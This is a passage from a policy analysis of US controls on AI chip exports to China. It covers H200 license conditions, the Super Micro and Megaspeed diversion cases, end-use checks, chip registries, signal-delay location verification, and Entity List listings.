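Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the quantity that customers in the United States have received for domestic use, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that this could allow up to a million chips. The cap is not a fixed total and rises with American sales. The exporter supplies the American figure, although Nvidia does not always know where server builders send its chips.

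The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. These conditions protect American buyers but do not affect what Chinese buyers can do with the chips they receive.

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test each shipment there before export. The laboratory can test a sample it picks itself, and it checks the chips' computing power, memory and link speeds against the license application. Testing is probably the most reliable license condition, because the laboratory has the chips in hand and may have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. The tests would catch an exporter that shipped a faster chip under the H200's name.

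**Customer vetting.** The Chinese buyer must describe how it will screen its customers and keep forbidden users, such as military bodies and companies on the Entity List, from renting the chips over the internet. The exporter sends this description to BIS, along with a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A cloud company must also agree not to pass models trained on the chips to anyone it has not disclosed.

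BIS relies on the importer's word for this last condition, much as Britain would have relied on Pakistan's assurance about inverters. If the importer's statement is false, BIS has grounds to refuse the next license and perhaps to bring a case. But American officials may not be able to visit the data center, and if they do, they can't see who is logged in.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* points out that chips made abroad, such as the H200, must therefore enter the United States first and are subject to a 25 percent duty. This is how the government collects the 25 percent share that Trump announced. The detour is also useful for enforcement because every chip licensed under the policy passes through American customs and an American laboratory, while most AI chips bound for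 other countries pass through neither.

### From approvals to deliveries

BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year, a trivial addition to 30,500, but the applications were for very large quantities. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the Commerce Department's records on Nvidia and AMD licenses for China. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the records showed approvals for nearly 900,000 chips in six months. If applications came in at the rate BIS had forecast, there were about 50 in that time, covering something like 18,000 chips each on average. BIS had time to study 50 applications closely, so the number of cases is a poor excuse for weak vetting.

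Far fewer chips had arrived. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was again limiting imports. In August it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licenses, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

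Some of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. The Pentagon had added Tencent to that list in January 2025. A listing does not by itself forbid an export, and the export rules define a military end user more narrowly. BIS could therefore lawfully approve such a buyer, but the approvals show that the Commerce and Defense departments disagreed about which companies were safe to supply.

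They may also reflect pressure from Kessler. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that he had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of the same report. Earlier in 2026, the chip industry's complaints about delays had raised the question of whether his personal reviews were slowing licenses.

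#### New Matrix

BIS cleared a Chinese company called New Matrix to assemble H200s into AI computers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) carries a New York Times investigation of the company. Reporters visited its listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found an empty concrete shell. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it. The company was 17 months old. Chinese corporate records connected its owners to a private equity fund that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024, and two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes a second approved company with similar problems.

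An empty office does not prove diversion, because companies register addresses they do not use and New Matrix may have a workshop elsewhere. The newspaper did not show that the company had received any chips or passed them to a forbidden user. But BIS had required a review of the buyer because it was unknown, and visiting the registered address is one of the simplest checks. In 1978 a British diplomat who happened to know a Pakistani textile mill recognized that the cover story for a batch of inverters was false. BIS completed 54 pre-license checks in fiscal 2025, across all goods and countries.

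Unlike smuggling, licensing left a record of who was to handle the chips, which the reporters and Congress could later examine. The weakness was in how officials judged the buyer, and nuclear licensing would share it if its officials approved companies they knew nothing about.

### Individual licenses, trusted buyers and small orders

BIS can license each sale, approve trusted buyers for many purchases at once, or exempt small orders. The Diffusion Rule would have combined all three approaches. The best choice depends mostly on who is buying.

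Individual licenses make sense for large orders from buyers that BIS does not know, in China or in countries where diversion is common. These orders are few enough that someone can visit the buyer and trace its owners. Even so, the procedure is much weaker than the one for an enrichment valve. BIS usually has no binding promise from the buyer's government and no international inspectors at the site, and it starts without a nearly complete list of legitimate users. It also has less time, because chips go out of date quickly. If BIS licensed every sale worldwide, even 10,000 extra applications would raise its workload by a third and leave officers less time for the suspicious ones.

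Approving trusted buyers works best for the giant cloud companies. Five American firms own most of the world's AI computing power, and examining each shipment to their own data centers would waste effort. BIS would no longer review each sale, but it could examine the operator more thoroughly, including its security, customers and records. In one respect this is closer to nuclear safeguards than a license is, because BIS would keep checking the same operator. But BIS would depend heavily on the operator's own account of who rents its chips.

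BIS can also withdraw a buyer's trusted status. In September 2025 it did so for Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China, which had been importing American manufacturing equipment without individual licenses. The threat is effective against a factory because it constantly needs parts and materials. A data center that loses its status keeps the chips it already has, which work for years. The operator mainly loses access to the next generation of chips, which matters a great deal to Microsoft but very little to a company set up for a single purchase.

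An exemption for small orders weakens control the most, because no official reviews the buyer before the chips ship, but it is hard to avoid in a market with thousands of customers. BIS could at least require exporters to report every recipient once a year, as the NRC does for reactor parts sent under a general license. It could then combine the orders of companies that share an owner or an address, so that a smuggler couldn't get ten allowances by setting up ten front companies. It could also set the limit much lower than 1,700 H100s, since a university laboratory rarely needs $40 million worth of chips in a year. With a limit of 100 H100s, a smuggler would need 170 companies to buy as many chips as ten could have bought under the Diffusion Rule.

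## The Super Micro case: end-use checks and location verification

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges in *United States v. Liaw* against three men associated with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors say nobody had a license to send the servers in the case to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker.

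The case centers on a Southeast Asian customer that prosecutors call Company-1. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed Company-1's executives to place the orders, supposedly for the company's own use, and that the real customers were in China. The $2.5 billion covers all of Company-1's purchases, and the announcement gives a figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they were worth at least $510 million. That would buy roughly 20,000 H100s at about $25,000 each, though the true number is probably lower because a server has other expensive parts and some of these contained newer chips.

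As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, which would make about 17,000 chips. A Commerce Department officer inspected separately in December. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and their associates showed both sets of inspectors nonworking substitutes for servers that had already gone to China. If so, the August count can't be used to work out how many real servers were still there.

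### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, lists conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March charges did not include the obstruction count. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12 and reports that Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. A judge will sentence him in September 2027.

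Sun's plea establishes his guilt but does not prove the charges against the other two men. If he testifies, the defense will point out that he has a reason to please the prosecutors. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

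Liaw's trial was originally scheduled for November 2026. The court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to the defense (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). EconoTimes reported on December 1 that Liaw was due in court on May 3, 2027, so the court may have postponed the trial again.

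Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026), Super Micro's chief executive described the company as a victim of schemes that had deceived both its compliance team and the federal authorities. In July 2026, authorities in Taiwan detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in a parallel investigation of sales to a technology company. In August, Super Micro announced that an investigation led by independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The company had also disciplined or dismissed several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) notes that the company gave few details about the findings.

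Export rules expect a seller to ask who its customer is and to act on the answer. The managing director of Emerson's industrial controls business did this in 1978, when he reported his own company's suspicious order to the British government. In the Super Micro case, by contrast, prosecutors allege that a board member knew where the servers were going and helped hide it from the compliance staff. When the people who know the customer are the ones making the sale, relying on the seller works badly, and the government needs another way to check.

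### Who does the checking

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. They covered every kind of good the bureau controls, from machine tools to firearms, and BIS does not publish how many involved AI chips. Only 54 were pre-license checks, about one for every 560 license applications the bureau processed in a year. The other 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped.

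Export control officers, who are BIS agents stationed at American embassies and consulates, did about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,600. BIS had only about a dozen of these officers in 2024. If the number was about the same in fiscal 2025, each completed around 135 checks on average, or more than two a week, and many officers cover several countries. Congress has since provided for more officers in Taiwan and Finland, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

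A check before delivery is more useful than one afterward because it can keep the goods out of the wrong hands. The same article describes three people who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using buyers in Thailand as cover. Compliance controls at one of the companies involved stopped the purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed, neither requiring a government inspector to travel. These charges are also unproven, but if they are accurate, the seller's questions kept more than a thousand servers from being diverted.

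The December 2025 inspection of Company-1 came about seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China, too late for any inspection to bring them back. It could still have ended further sales to the customer and given investigators evidence, which is useful against a company that keeps ordering.

The Commerce Department chose the right customer to check, sending an officer to the buyer at the center of its largest chip case. If the allegations are true, the problem was how little the officer could establish during the visit. In the 1990s, too, officials rated every completed visit to an exported computer as favorable. Such ratings are only as reliable as the checks behind them, and looking at a box is a poor way to tell whether it contains a working computer.

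Based on the case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, verify them on arrival, look for signs of tampering, and make sure that the equipment runs. These checks are inexpensive, but they require someone on site who can test a server, and an embassy officer who inspects machine tools one day and chemicals the next may need help.

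### What 100 random visits would find

Even with better inspections, BIS must decide how many to conduct. Suppose that 5,000 companies outside the United States buy controlled AI chips and that 2 percent of them, or 100, divert what they buy. Suppose also that BIS visits 100 randomly chosen buyers once each and always recognizes a diverter.

Each visit has a 98 percent chance of going to an honest buyer, so the chance that all 100 visits do is about 0.98^100, or 13 percent. BIS therefore has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one diverter. But because it visits only 2 percent of the buyers, on average it will find two of the 100 diverters and miss the other 98.

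Both figures are correct. The 87 percent is useful to an official who wants to know whether diversion is happening at all, but the 2 percent is the relevant figure for anybody who wants to keep the chips out of China. To find half of the diverters, BIS would have to make 2,500 random visits, well above its annual total for all goods.

If inspectors can be fooled, and a visit exposes a diverter only half the time, the chance that BIS finds at least one falls to slightly under two-thirds, and it finds one on average instead of two. Each diverter then faces a 1 percent risk per year of being exposed by a visit. Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that monitors gray-market chip sales, told Gerut that "the money is just too good", and a 1 percent risk is unlikely to deter smugglers, even with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

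BIS can choose which buyers to visit based on signs of risk. Suppose it can identify 250 of the 5,000 buyers as suspicious, and that half of the diverters are among them. If it makes all 100 visits within that group, it will find about 20 diverters, ten times as many as with random visits. The signs could be simple, such as a young company with very large orders or a buyer that has no data center. Order size alone would have singled out Company-1, but not a company in Tampa, Florida, that prosecutors describe as a sham real estate business and connect to the shipment of 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China. BIS would also need to keep making some random visits, since smugglers learn what looks suspicious and targeted visits would find only the kinds of smugglers it already knew about.

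Small samples cause the same problem in a company's internal reviews. In 2024 a Super Micro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around the export controls or knew of any diversion. If the later charges are true, the scheme was already under way. Someone reviewing 11 transactions could easily miss one bad customer, or see only an order from that customer that looked genuine.

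The IAEA knows where the declared nuclear plants are and sends inspectors to all of them, so it does not face this sampling problem in the same form. It samples mostly within a plant, where an inspector might measure only some of the uranium containers. This works far better because an operator hiding a large loss has to tamper with many containers, and the inspector needs to pick only one of them. The IAEA can still miss a secret plant, as it did in Iraq, and a diverted server is likewise at a location that is not on any inspector's list.

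### Private auditors

BIS could cover many more buyers if somebody else made the visits. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent auditors to inspect data centers at the industry's expense. No such accreditation system exists yet. In the hypothetical market above, 100 auditors each visiting 50 companies a year could reach all 5,000 buyers.

In an audit, the buyer would first send the auditor its export license (if the sale needed one), its statement of end use, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the server racks, and the shipping records. At the data center, the auditor would compare a random sample of chips with the list. Photographs and the auditor's report would go into a BIS database. Avellar and Grunewald consider physical visits highly effective but too costly to be routine, and would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where another check had found something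 odd.

A video inspection is cheaper than a visit because the auditor doesn't have to travel. The buyer's staff would carry a camera through the building and follow the auditor's instructions, for example to open a particular rack or hold up a code. But AI can now generate convincing video in real time, and Avellar and Grunewald rate video below a visit for that reason. Unpredictable instructions make a forgery harder, but the auditor still can't touch the server.

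Private auditors have a conflict of interest because they depend on the companies they inspect for their income. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but a firm with a reputation to protect will sometimes give up a paying client, as EY did when it resigned as Super Micro's financial auditor in the middle of an audit in 2024. A resignation is only a warning, though, and the company's own review afterward found no evidence of fraud. The Super Micro indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor to review Company-1. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fund, and having a second firm repeat a few inspections without notice. These measures would each take BIS staff time, but much less than doing all the visits.

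### Serial-number records

An auditor or officer inspecting a data center needs to know what should be there, and BIS's current records are not well suited to this. License applications and export filings show the quantities shipped to a buyer over time, but not what the buyer has now. The general record-keeping rules do not require companies to maintain an inventory. Only operators of data centers that BIS has approved as validated end users must keep inventory logs and report to the bureau twice a year.

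Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry listing each controlled chip's serial number and owner. A company that sold chips to another company abroad would have to report the sale, much as a car's seller does. The registry would be easier to keep for exports from the United States than for later sales between foreign companies.

With a registry of serial numbers, an inspector can often detect missing servers by checking a few at random. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in a case in which 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips allegedly entered China. Suppose an inspector had gone to the buyer with a list of all 130 serial numbers and asked to see five picked at random. If 74 servers were gone, the chance that at least one of the five would have been missing is about 99 percent. If the buyer had chosen the five, the inspector would have learned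 almost nothing, because the buyer could have picked from the 56 that remained.

People can copy a serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald treat labels only as a first screen. Each advanced AI chip also contains its own secret cryptographic key. An inspector can send a running chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to compute a reply that no other chip can produce. A nonworking substitute would fail this test.

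Under this proposal, a registry would also let BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner who no longer had the chip, or had it in another country, would struggle to meet the deadline. Removing a chip from a server would be a familiar task for data centers, which already do it when chips fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that its staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. The main burden would be on the embassies, which would need secure storage and people who can recognize a fake. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

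### Locating a chip by signal delay

The same cryptographic key makes it possible to check a chip's location remotely. This works because a signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply one millisecond later, the signal can have traveled at most 100 kilometers each way.

The test needs a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, and works as follows:

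1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number over the internet and starts a clock.
2. The chip computes a reply with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark server stops the clock and checks that the reply came from that particular chip. Because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server multiplies the delay in milliseconds by 100. The result is the greatest possible distance to the chip in kilometers.

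Suppose a company has bought chips for a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark server is in Singapore. A chip replies after 3 milliseconds, so it is within 300 kilometers of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in mainland China, though it might not be in the right building or even in Malaysia.

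If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers of the landmark, an area that includes Johor, Hong Kong and much of southern China. Real signals rarely take the shortest route, and busy equipment along the way adds delay, so a nearby chip can also reply slowly. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark only when the reply is fast.

An investigator could show that a chip was in China only with a fast reply to a landmark close to the country. For example, a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hong Kong would put the chip within 200 kilometers of the city and rule out Johor. A smuggler has no reason to let the chip reply, so BIS would mostly be looking for chips that had stopped replying or never started. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a capable operator could distort the measurements, and they recommend placing many landmarks near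 high-risk countries and keeping a registry of where each chip should be.

The method would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software that runs on the chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. Nvidia could fund a year of that network with the revenue from a few hundred H100s. Researchers have already built a basic version of the method that works on the H100.

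### Before the chip is switched on

A chip can reply to a landmark server only once it is installed, turned on and connected to a network. While it is on a ship or in a warehouse, a location check cannot show whether it is in Malaysia or on its way to Shenzhen. This is a serious gap, because chips may well be diverted at that stage. Company-1 was supposedly keeping servers in storage, so if BIS had been using location checks in 2025, there would have been an innocent explanation for why those servers didn't reply.

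BIS could narrow the gap by requiring each chip to report within, say, 90 days of delivery, unless the owner had told the bureau about a delay. For the servers that allegedly left for China between late April and mid-May 2025, the 90 days would have run out by mid-August, the month of Super Micro's own audit and four months before the government's inspection. BIS would have had a list of several thousand chips with the same owner that had failed to report, which is a much better reason for a visit than random selection.

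Honest buyers would also miss the deadline, because new data centers often wait months for a power connection and some companies buy spares to replace chips that fail. An officer would have to sort these cases from the suspicious ones, perhaps by asking for a construction permit or sending an auditor to the warehouse. By the time a deadline passes, a diverted chip may already be working in China. Nvidia told Gerut that it gives no service or support to diverted systems, which makes them harder to run but does not turn them off.

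A location check also cannot reveal who is renting the chip over the internet.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to introduce it first on its Blackwell chips. The software is part of a program that helps data center operators keep track of their equipment, and customers decide whether to install it.

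An honest operator can use the results to reassure its suppliers or BIS, but a diverter will not install the program, so the tool helps enforcement only if somebody makes it compulsory. BIS could require it as a condition of a license, at least for sales that need one, and Nvidia could refuse large orders from customers that decline it.

Representative Bill Huizenga's bipartisan Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced AI chips for export. The bill refers to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, rather than prescribing signal delay. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as proposed legislation that September.

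The wording leaves the Commerce Department to decide how precise the location must be, how often a chip must respond, and what happens when it doesn't. If the department accepted a declaration from the owner, for example, the requirement would add very little to the paperwork companies already provide. Requiring a daily response from every chip would be much stricter, and would affect thousands of customers who have done nothing wrong.

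### False alarms and trust

False alarms matter because of those customers. Suppose BIS checks one million exported chips every month, and 1 percent respond slowly or not at all for innocent reasons. BIS would then see 10,000 unexplained delays or failures to respond each month. Even if every 100 of them shared a cause, such as a network failure at one data center, BIS would have 100 cases to investigate each month, or 1,200 a year. That is two-thirds as many as all the end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025.

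Some of these alarms are easy to avoid. Congestion can slow a signal but never speed it up, so the landmark server can test each chip many times and keep only the fastest reply. Operators can also move a landmark closer to a data center whose traffic always takes a detour. Cutting off a hospital's or a bank's computing because of a slow reply would be reckless, so any remaining alarm should lead to a question to the owner and then perhaps a video inspection. Avellar and Grunewald envisage this kind of sequence, with officers traveling only when the cheaper checks have failed to explain the problem.

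In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued that a remote "kill switch" would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. This is a good argument against a kill switch but a weaker one against a location check, which only needs the chip to respond to a random number. The check doesn't require access to the customer's data or the power to turn anything off. Foreign buyers may still doubt that an American company's software does only what the company claims. Nvidia could reduce some of that doubt by letting outside experts inspect the code.

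The US government has to trust the results as well. In Nvidia's system, the company that sells the chips also runs the servers that locate them, and it would have to report its own customers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who took control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements. BIS could run some landmarks itself, or have the accredited auditors run them, and compare the results with Nvidia's. If they differed, the bureau would at least know which data center to visit.

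## Megaspeed: company blacklists and new corporate owners

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, has imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. The central issue in its case is ownership, which a location check cannot establish even if it shows that a server is in Malaysia. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a US license to receive high-end AI chips, even at sites outside China. If somebody in China really controls Megaspeed, its suppliers needed licenses they did not have. US authorities have been investigating the company since 2024 but have not announced any charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

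### The sale of November 2023

Megaspeed came out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Thairath Online reports that 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary about five months after the US chip controls of October 2022. The buyer was Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. Thairath Online also reports that Huang Le Ltd. sold Megaspeed in November 2023 to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Huang was still Megaspeed's chief executive in mid-2025, but Tan has since taken the position.

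Four days after the sale, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire notes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the sale came three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed changed hands just before those rules took effect on November 17, though not necessarily because of them.

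Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, enough for about 230 H100s. It had total assets of $33 million, no customers, and no experience running data centers. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, then agreed to become its anchor customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars, which it spent on chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a license because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company.

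Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that Megaspeed raised "many red flags" and that Nvidia's executives should have questioned whether to let it have the chips. Megaspeed's ownership was probably a red flag, but its small balance sheet was a weaker one. Cloud start-ups often borrow against one large customer's contract to buy their first chips, so a big order from a company like Megaspeed would have looked fairly ordinary to a reseller.

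### 136,000 chips

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2023 to November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath Online. The shipments contained about 136,000 chips, at an average of nearly $34,000 each. More than half were Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China. C4ADS (2026) cites the same total and identifies a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

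US officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials can make a rough comparison of this kind using electricity. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 136,000 such chips would need roughly 170 megawatts before cooling, and Blackwell chips need more. Officials can look for that much power in building permits and utility contracts without counting chips. A shortfall would be a good reason to send an inspector, though it would not prove diversion, since a fast-growing company may keep thousands of servers in storage or in buildings it has not announced.

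Even a complete count of the chips, with every serial number checked, would not show whether the shipments were legal, because that depends on who owned Megaspeed. If Megaspeed was independent, the rules at the time generally allowed it to keep the chips in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba. If its real parent was a Chinese company, the unlicensed shipments broke the rules even if every chip was still in its rack.

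### Nvidia stops selling and others continue

On November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) published a joint statement with the Commerce Department that gives a short chronology. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed the same month and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement does not give the results of the check.

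Nvidia's decision did not bind anybody else. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the June cutoff (reported in Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price of its other imports, that would be about 23,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer and more expensive. McGuire suggests they may have come from Aivres, an American server company that had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers.

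Nvidia could have pressed its server builders to drop Megaspeed too, but only the government could require every seller to apply for a license. BIS could have sent an "is informed" letter to each supplier it knew of, or added Megaspeed to the Entity List to cover all suppliers at once. It did not list Megaspeed until 17 months after Nvidia's decision.

The reasons for the delay are in dispute. According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the New York Times reported that Commerce's investigation stopped in 2025 after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and told them that senior Commerce officials had agreed to it. Commerce officials denied that their superiors had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered. Agencies sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed very likely already knew it was under scrutiny because two governments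 had inspected it.

### The listing and the companies' answers

On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to supply these companies with anything covered by US export rules, including chips, spare parts and software. BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place.

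BIS did not have to prove more than that, because the government can list an organization if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organization poses a significant risk to US security or foreign policy. This standard is far lower than the standard for a criminal conviction, and BIS could probably have met it well before November 2026. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

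One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its reputation. A week earlier, Megaspeed had told the Associated Press that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation. Megaspeed says the press reports about its business lack verifiable evidence.

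Nvidia has responded that it cut Megaspeed off. Its lawyer also told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at the company as she claimed. In a statement for a closed House hearing on December 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China and that he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Two days later, the Senate Banking Committee publicly questioned him about the sales and his undisclosed relationship with her (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

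According to McGuire, Huang told the senators he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China through smugglers. He said he had not known at the time of any diversion by Megaspeed and could not be accountable for the companies his customers sold to. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number. McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings could have established, because without it nobody can judge the damage.

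The law only partly supports Huang's point about his customers. Nvidia would be liable if it knew of a diversion, and the law counts willfully avoiding the facts as knowledge. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* quotes the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee using a phrase very close to that test. His remark is a political judgment, but a court would consider what Nvidia's staff knew about Megaspeed's owners when they certified the company and filled its orders.

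### Why names are a weak target

Anyone can register a company in Singapore for a few hundred dollars, usually within a day or two. Before BIS can list that company, it has to discover the company, collect facts about it, win a vote among several departments and publish a rule. In the meantime, the new company can place orders, and sellers who check the list won't find its name.

BIS has often responded by adding names in bulk, as it did with 140 companies in December 2024. One January 2025 rule, available on govinfo, covers 16 companies in China and Singapore, half of them with "Sophgo" or "Sophon" in their names. They mostly belong to one group of chip companies, but BIS had to list them individually.

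The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (October 2025) contains 26 organizations and three addresses. Listing addresses is sensible because companies are cheap to register. A smuggler gains nothing by registering another firm in the same office, so he must also rent a new office, which is more trouble but still not much. According to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026), the list did not grow again until the Megaspeed rule 13 months later.

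A company of Megaspeed's size is harder to replace than a shell company. Anyone starting again would need new lenders, data center space with enough power, and a customer as large as Alibaba. The listing will therefore probably hurt Megaspeed, but it came after the company had received its $4.6 billion of hardware, and most of those chips should work for years.

#### Inspur and Aivres

Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, has been on the Entity List since March 2023. According to McGuire, companies can sell AI chips to its American affiliate, Aivres, without a license because US export controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

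Aivres can then build the chips into servers and ship them to a customer in Southeast Asia. Until November 2026, that export generally needed no license either if the customer was not Chinese. Each step can be lawful, and neither Nvidia nor the final customer has to deal with a company named on the list. BIS listed several more Inspur companies by name in March 2025, but not Aivres.

#### Sugon and Nettrix

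The United States listed Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, in June 2019. Within about a year, former Sugon executives founded a new server company, Nettrix, which grew into a major supplier of AI servers in China. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025, so for about five years American companies could deal with it on the same terms as with any other unlisted Chinese company.

Nettrix was a real manufacturer with its own engineers and customers, which makes the case harder than one involving a front company. BIS had listed Sugon partly because of what its people could build, and some of those people could do the same work at another company. Tracing shareholders might not have revealed the connection to Sugon, since a founder's former employer need not own any of the new company.

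### Following the headquarters

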